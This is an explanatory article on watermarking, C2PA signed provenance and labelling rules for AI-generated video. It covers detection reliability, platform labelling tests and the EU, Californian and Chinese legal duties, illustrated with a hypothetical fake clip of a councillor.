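A strict threshold also misses some marked clips. If each bit has a 90 per cent chance of being right after processing, and the errors are independent, a marked clip passes 95 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per bit, it passes only 36 per cent of the time. *SynthID-Image* therefore treats when to give no verdict as a design decision. A program might return "uncertain" for a clip with 37 matching bits.

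Tracing a clip to one user is harder than recognising that it came from a service. If the service gave each of a million users a different 48-bit message and compared an unmarked clip with all of them, it would expect 1.7 accidental matches, so it would need a longer message or a stricter matching threshold before accusing anyone.

### Marks that begin in the noise

Some systems add the watermark during generation. One method hides a 48-bit message in the random numbers from which diffusion starts. The noise grid for a five-second Wan clip has 2,096,640 numbers, enough for 43,680 copies of each bit. The service scrambles the copies with a secret key, so that the grid still looks random, then makes each number positive or negative according to its bit. To recover the message, detection software compresses the clip, runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the original noise, unscrambles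 it and, for each bit, takes the most common value among its copies.

The repetition makes up for poor estimates. If the watermark reader recovers each sign correctly only 51 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a majority vote across 43,680 copies is still right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Tree-Ring, a still-image watermark that also starts in the noise, stayed more than 90 per cent accurate after cropping removed 90 per cent of the pixels.

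Video watermarks must also survive changes in timing. Zhu and Zhao (2026) report in *SIGMark* that earlier marks of this kind become extremely weak when somebody changes the timing of a clip from a modern generator. Wan's encoder, for example, merges frames in groups of four, so trimming two frames from the start misaligns the groups with those in which the generator placed the message. Zhu and Zhao's system works out the grouping and order of the frames before reading the message, and they report very high accuracy after changes to both the timing and the picture. Re-encoding also remains a problem that new designs try to solve. *COVER* (2026), for example, uses a generative video model to make watermarks withstand compression.

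A mark in the noise can work less well when the input is an existing video and only part of it is replaced. Suppose an editor generates only the banknotes in the councillor's hands, in an area of 100 by 100 pixels, and pastes the original recording back everywhere else. Only 2.5 per cent of the frame still contains the mark, which leaves about 1,090 copies of each bit. At 51 per cent accuracy per copy, the majority vote would be right on each bit only about three times in four, and the clip would usually fail the 40-bit test. An encoder that marks the finished clip avoids this by covering the whole frame, but because that includes the genuine room, the mark doesn't show which part is false.

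*SPDMark* (2025) puts the watermark in the generator's weights instead. It shifts selected weights according to a key, so that each frame carries its own mark, with almost no extra computation. This could be useful for downloadable models because it doesn't rely on users to run a separate marking program, although further training might weaken the mark.

A photograph given to a video generator may already contain a watermark, and *WaTeRFlow* (2025) tests whether that watermark is still readable in the resulting video. Its method recovered more of the watermark's message than rival methods did in every frame the researchers checked, with two types of generator. A council could watermark its official portraits this way and check suspicious clips for the watermark. Finding it would show which portrait the clip started from, but not that the clip was generated, since a genuine slideshow could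 contain the same portrait.

### A signed record of origin and edits

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is an industry group that publishes the main standard for signed metadata. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls each statement in a record an assertion. If the resident edits the councillor's recording with software that follows the standard, the software creates a record in these steps:

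1. It writes assertions about what happened, such as which program changed the clip and whether it used AI.
2. It lists the source materials, which the standard calls ingredients, and how the new clip relates to each.
3. It calculates a hash of the footage, a short code that almost certainly changes if anybody alters the footage. The hash binds the record to this particular file.
4. It combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. A certificate identifies the company or device that holds the key.

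A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted signers. If an ingredient has its own record, the viewer can follow the history back another step.

Under the standard, an ingredient can be the parent that a clip was made from, a component placed inside the clip, or an input to a process such as an AI model. The recording would be the parent of the banknotes clip, and the still would be an input to the car-park clip. No other mark described here can record this distinction. It matters because a parent supplies most of the footage, while an input may supply only a face.

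In practice the history may lack detail, because C2PA's guidance for developers recommends creating records as rarely as possible, at significant moments such as a file's creation or its export from an editing program. The standard also doesn't rate histories as good or bad. A valid record shows who signed the statements and that nobody has altered the file since, but the signer may still have lied.

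The larger weakness is that ordinary sharing destroys the record. Re-encoding changes the data, so the hash no longer matches, and *SynthID-Image* notes that software often strips metadata by accident. A hidden watermark can help by carrying a number that identifies a stored copy of the lost record, which is a good reason to use watermarks and signed metadata together.

### A missing mark and a signed recording

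A clip without a watermark may be genuine, may come from a generator that adds none, or may have lost its mark before reaching the viewer. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that the petition clip is fake, and only 20 per cent of such fakes still contain a readable watermark when they reach a phone. If the program finds a watermark, the probability that the clip is fake rises to nearly 100 per cent. If it finds none, the probability falls only to 44 per cent, so the councillor's opponents couldn't reasonably treat the result as proof that the clip is genuine.

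A watermark shows that a particular company's software produced or processed the pixels, which may mean only that somebody enlarged a real recording. A politician could point to the mark on a genuine but embarrassing clip and claim that it is fake.

In signed capture, a camera signs footage as it records, using a key stored in its hardware, to provide evidence that the recording is genuine. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signatures in 2023. In 2025, Sony added them to a video camcorder and Google added them to photographs taken with the Pixel 10's camera app. If the council's webcast camera signed its recordings, the councillor could show that the webcast, in which she never touches the petition, had not been altered since the meeting.

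A valid signature doesn't prove that a video shows a real event. A camera pointed at a good screen will sign a recording of a generated clip, and a stolen key or faulty software can produce false signatures. In 2025 a photographer found a flaw that made a Nikon camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Most phones and cameras don't sign video, so a missing signature is not by itself a reason to distrust a recording.

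Signed records can also expose the person filming. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with people who film abuses, told the drafters of Europe's code of practice that existing data-protection law was not enough. People disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so companies would apply the law differently.

### Who marks clips, and whether platforms show it

Google adds its SynthID watermark to footage from its own generators, and the Gemini app has been able to check videos for it since December 2025. In July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarks based on SynthID. A detector normally recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so without shared tools, someone with a clip of unknown origin might have to try a separate detector for every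 generator.

Runway announced C2PA records for its Gen-3 model in 2024, and ByteDance's TikTok began using such records to label uploads that year. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have signed the European code of practice, but neither Runway nor ByteDance is on the list of signatories, which the European Commission (2026) last updated on 18 November. Companies that haven't signed are still subject to the law. The list has 103 names for the part on marking by generator companies and 219 for the part on labelling by users.

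A mark in the file helps ordinary viewers only if the platform keeps it and shows them a label. Reinisch (2026) recounts in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Meta has labelled AI content on its platforms under a policy it announced in February 2024. Independent tests in October 2025 found that platforms often failed to label such content. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora clip with its C2PA record to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in the video's description. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled about 30 per cent of them.

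The two tests measured different things. The Post followed one clip closely, while Indicator used many posts from several generators, and some of those posts may have had no readable mark. Both tests took place before the main European and Californian duties began, so platforms may have improved since. Still, they show that marking by generator companies achieves little on its own. For example, if 70 per cent of fakes came from services that mark their output, and platforms labelled 30 per cent of the marked ones, viewers would see a label on 21 per cent of fakes.

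### What the laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide video generators to put machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated video and to make a means of detecting them available. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, must tell viewers when a clip is a deepfake. Viewers must be able to see or hear this notice without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough.

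Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers had adopted a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 8 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add marks and detection. The grace period did not cover a user's duty to disclose deepfakes.

The resident probably has no such duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Somebody who regularly earns money from such clips counts as a professional. The Act would therefore cover a gossip account that a platform pays for popular posts, but not a neighbour with a grudge, even though the neighbour could do the councillor more damage.

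The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 define deepfakes broadly for professional users. The definition covers depictions of people and events that could plausibly exist, so a realistic clip of the invented mayor can qualify. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a notice, but the user can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

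The European Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, but they apply only once they are formally adopted in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Act's duties don't depend on when the guidelines are adopted.

The voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that the code combines signed metadata with hidden watermarks and makes fingerprinting or logging optional. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC thinks only C2PA fits the code's description. According to DLA Piper (2026), the code's date for interoperable watermark detection is 2 February 2027.

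California's AI Transparency Act and China's labelling measures divide the work differently. The table describes California's law as amended in 2025.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026 for generators; 2027 for large platforms; 2028 for new cameras | 1 September 2025 |
| Generator companies | Machine-readable marks and a means of detection | For services with over a million monthly users: a hidden disclosure, an optional visible one and a free checking tool | A record in the metadata, and a visible label when the service generates or significantly alters content |
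| People who post clips | Professional users disclose deepfakes | No general duty | Declare generated content |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Keep provenance data and let users inspect it | Check for marks and add labels |

Platforms have the clearest duties in China. If a clip's metadata identifies it as generated, the platform must label it as generated. If the metadata is missing, the platform must label the clip as possibly generated if the user says it was generated, or as suspected of being generated if the platform itself finds traces of generation. The uncertain labels are sensible, since a detector's result is much weaker evidence than readable metadata. But the rules let a service provide a clip without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it.

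California's rule for platforms, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses the failure that the Washington Post found. The state's rule for cameras will require manufacturers to let users record a photograph's or video's origin. Europe's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks, although the separate Digital Services Act can lead the largest platforms to label deceptive footage to reduce risks.

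### Three clips that are only partly generated

Labelling laws are easiest to apply when a generator makes a whole clip from a text prompt. When the input is an image or an existing video, someone has to decide how much of the result must be generated before it needs a mark, and what the label should tell viewers.

| Clip | Must the provider mark it in Europe? | What viewers may still not know |
|---|---|---|
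| The councillor's recording with banknotes added | Yes, because the added object changes the meaning | That her face, her words and the room are genuine |
| The still followed by a generated scene with the petition | Yes, because it shows an event that never happened | That the opening frame is genuine |
| An archive film after cleaning, colouring and enlargement | Usually not | Which colours and details the software invented |

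The Commission's guidelines are clear about the banknotes. Content that mixes human and generated material counts as synthetic, and a small edit needs a mark if it changes the meaning. The guidelines are harder to apply when an edit removes a person. They suggest that erasing a passer-by may be too minor to create a deepfake, but they require a mark when the removal changes the substance of a video. An editing program can't determine whether the person it erased was a passer-by or the only witness, so the provider's safest course is to mark every such edit.

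California's wording leaves some doubt about edits. Services must offer a visible disclosure for content their systems created or altered, but the wording on the compulsory hidden disclosure mentions only created content. A company could argue that the banknotes clip is an altered recording and so doesn't need the hidden disclosure. In China, adding a bribe to a recording very likely counts as a significant alteration.

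The petition clip is hard to label. Chinese rules require a label at the start of a video, which would put it on this clip's only genuine frame. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the European code's optional icons include one for fully generated content and one for partially modified content. "Partially modified" might lead a neighbour to think that most of the clip was real, although 80 of its 81 frames are invented, while "fully generated" would hide that the first frame came from a real meeting. A short sentence such as "made from one real photograph; the action is invented" would be more useful than either icon.

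A C2PA record could hold that information, but the guidelines don't require a full history of a clip. A provider can comply with a mark that shows only that AI generated or manipulated the content. The law therefore addresses deception about whether AI was involved, but doesn't require providers to disclose which parts a camera recorded.

The archive film has the opposite problem, because the exemption may be too wide. The guidelines list noise reduction, dust removal, sharpening, rescaling and colouring black-and-white footage among the minor edits that need no mark. Suppose the film shows a 1920s councillor wearing a rosette that looks grey, and the software colours it red. Viewers may conclude that he belonged to a party he opposed. This edit would need a mark under the general test of whether an edit changes the meaning, but a company that followed the list of examples might not add one.

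A rule that covered every processed frame would be no better. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) points out that cameras routinely correct faulty pixels, noise and lens distortion, and that removing noise can also remove some detail. Such a rule would give nearly every phone video the same label as the video of the councillor's invented bribe. Archives could instead publish the original beside the restored version, so that anybody could check the rosette.

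### Deceivers who do not label

A common objection to all these measures is that honest people will label their clips and deceivers will not. This is true of labels that users add themselves. Most of the AI-assisted political ads that researchers found in the American midterms had no disclaimer, and the resident has a strong incentive to leave one off the petition clip.

A deceiver has to do something to avoid marks that the generator company adds automatically, and the storm videos with Sora's logo show that many don't. Automatic marks also help when nobody intends to deceive. If the resident posts an obvious joke and somebody forwards it without the caption, a hidden watermark may be the only remaining sign that the clip is generated.

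People determined to deceive can download a model and run it without the marking program. WITNESS asked for stronger requirements for such models in the European code. From 2027, California will forbid websites that host generators from knowingly offering ones that add no disclosures, but neither measure affects copies that people already have.

Partial labelling also has a drawback. If most harmless generated clips have labels, viewers may assume that a clip without one is real, which would make the resident's unlabelled fake more convincing. Massin warns that overlapping labels and legal notices may also confuse people. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but experiments have found that general warnings reduce reliance on genuine footage too. Platforms can limit both problems by wording labels narrowly. For example, a label could read "This file contains a Google watermark", which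 somebody can check. An unlabelled clip needs a notice that its origin is unknown, so that viewers don't presume a camera recorded it.
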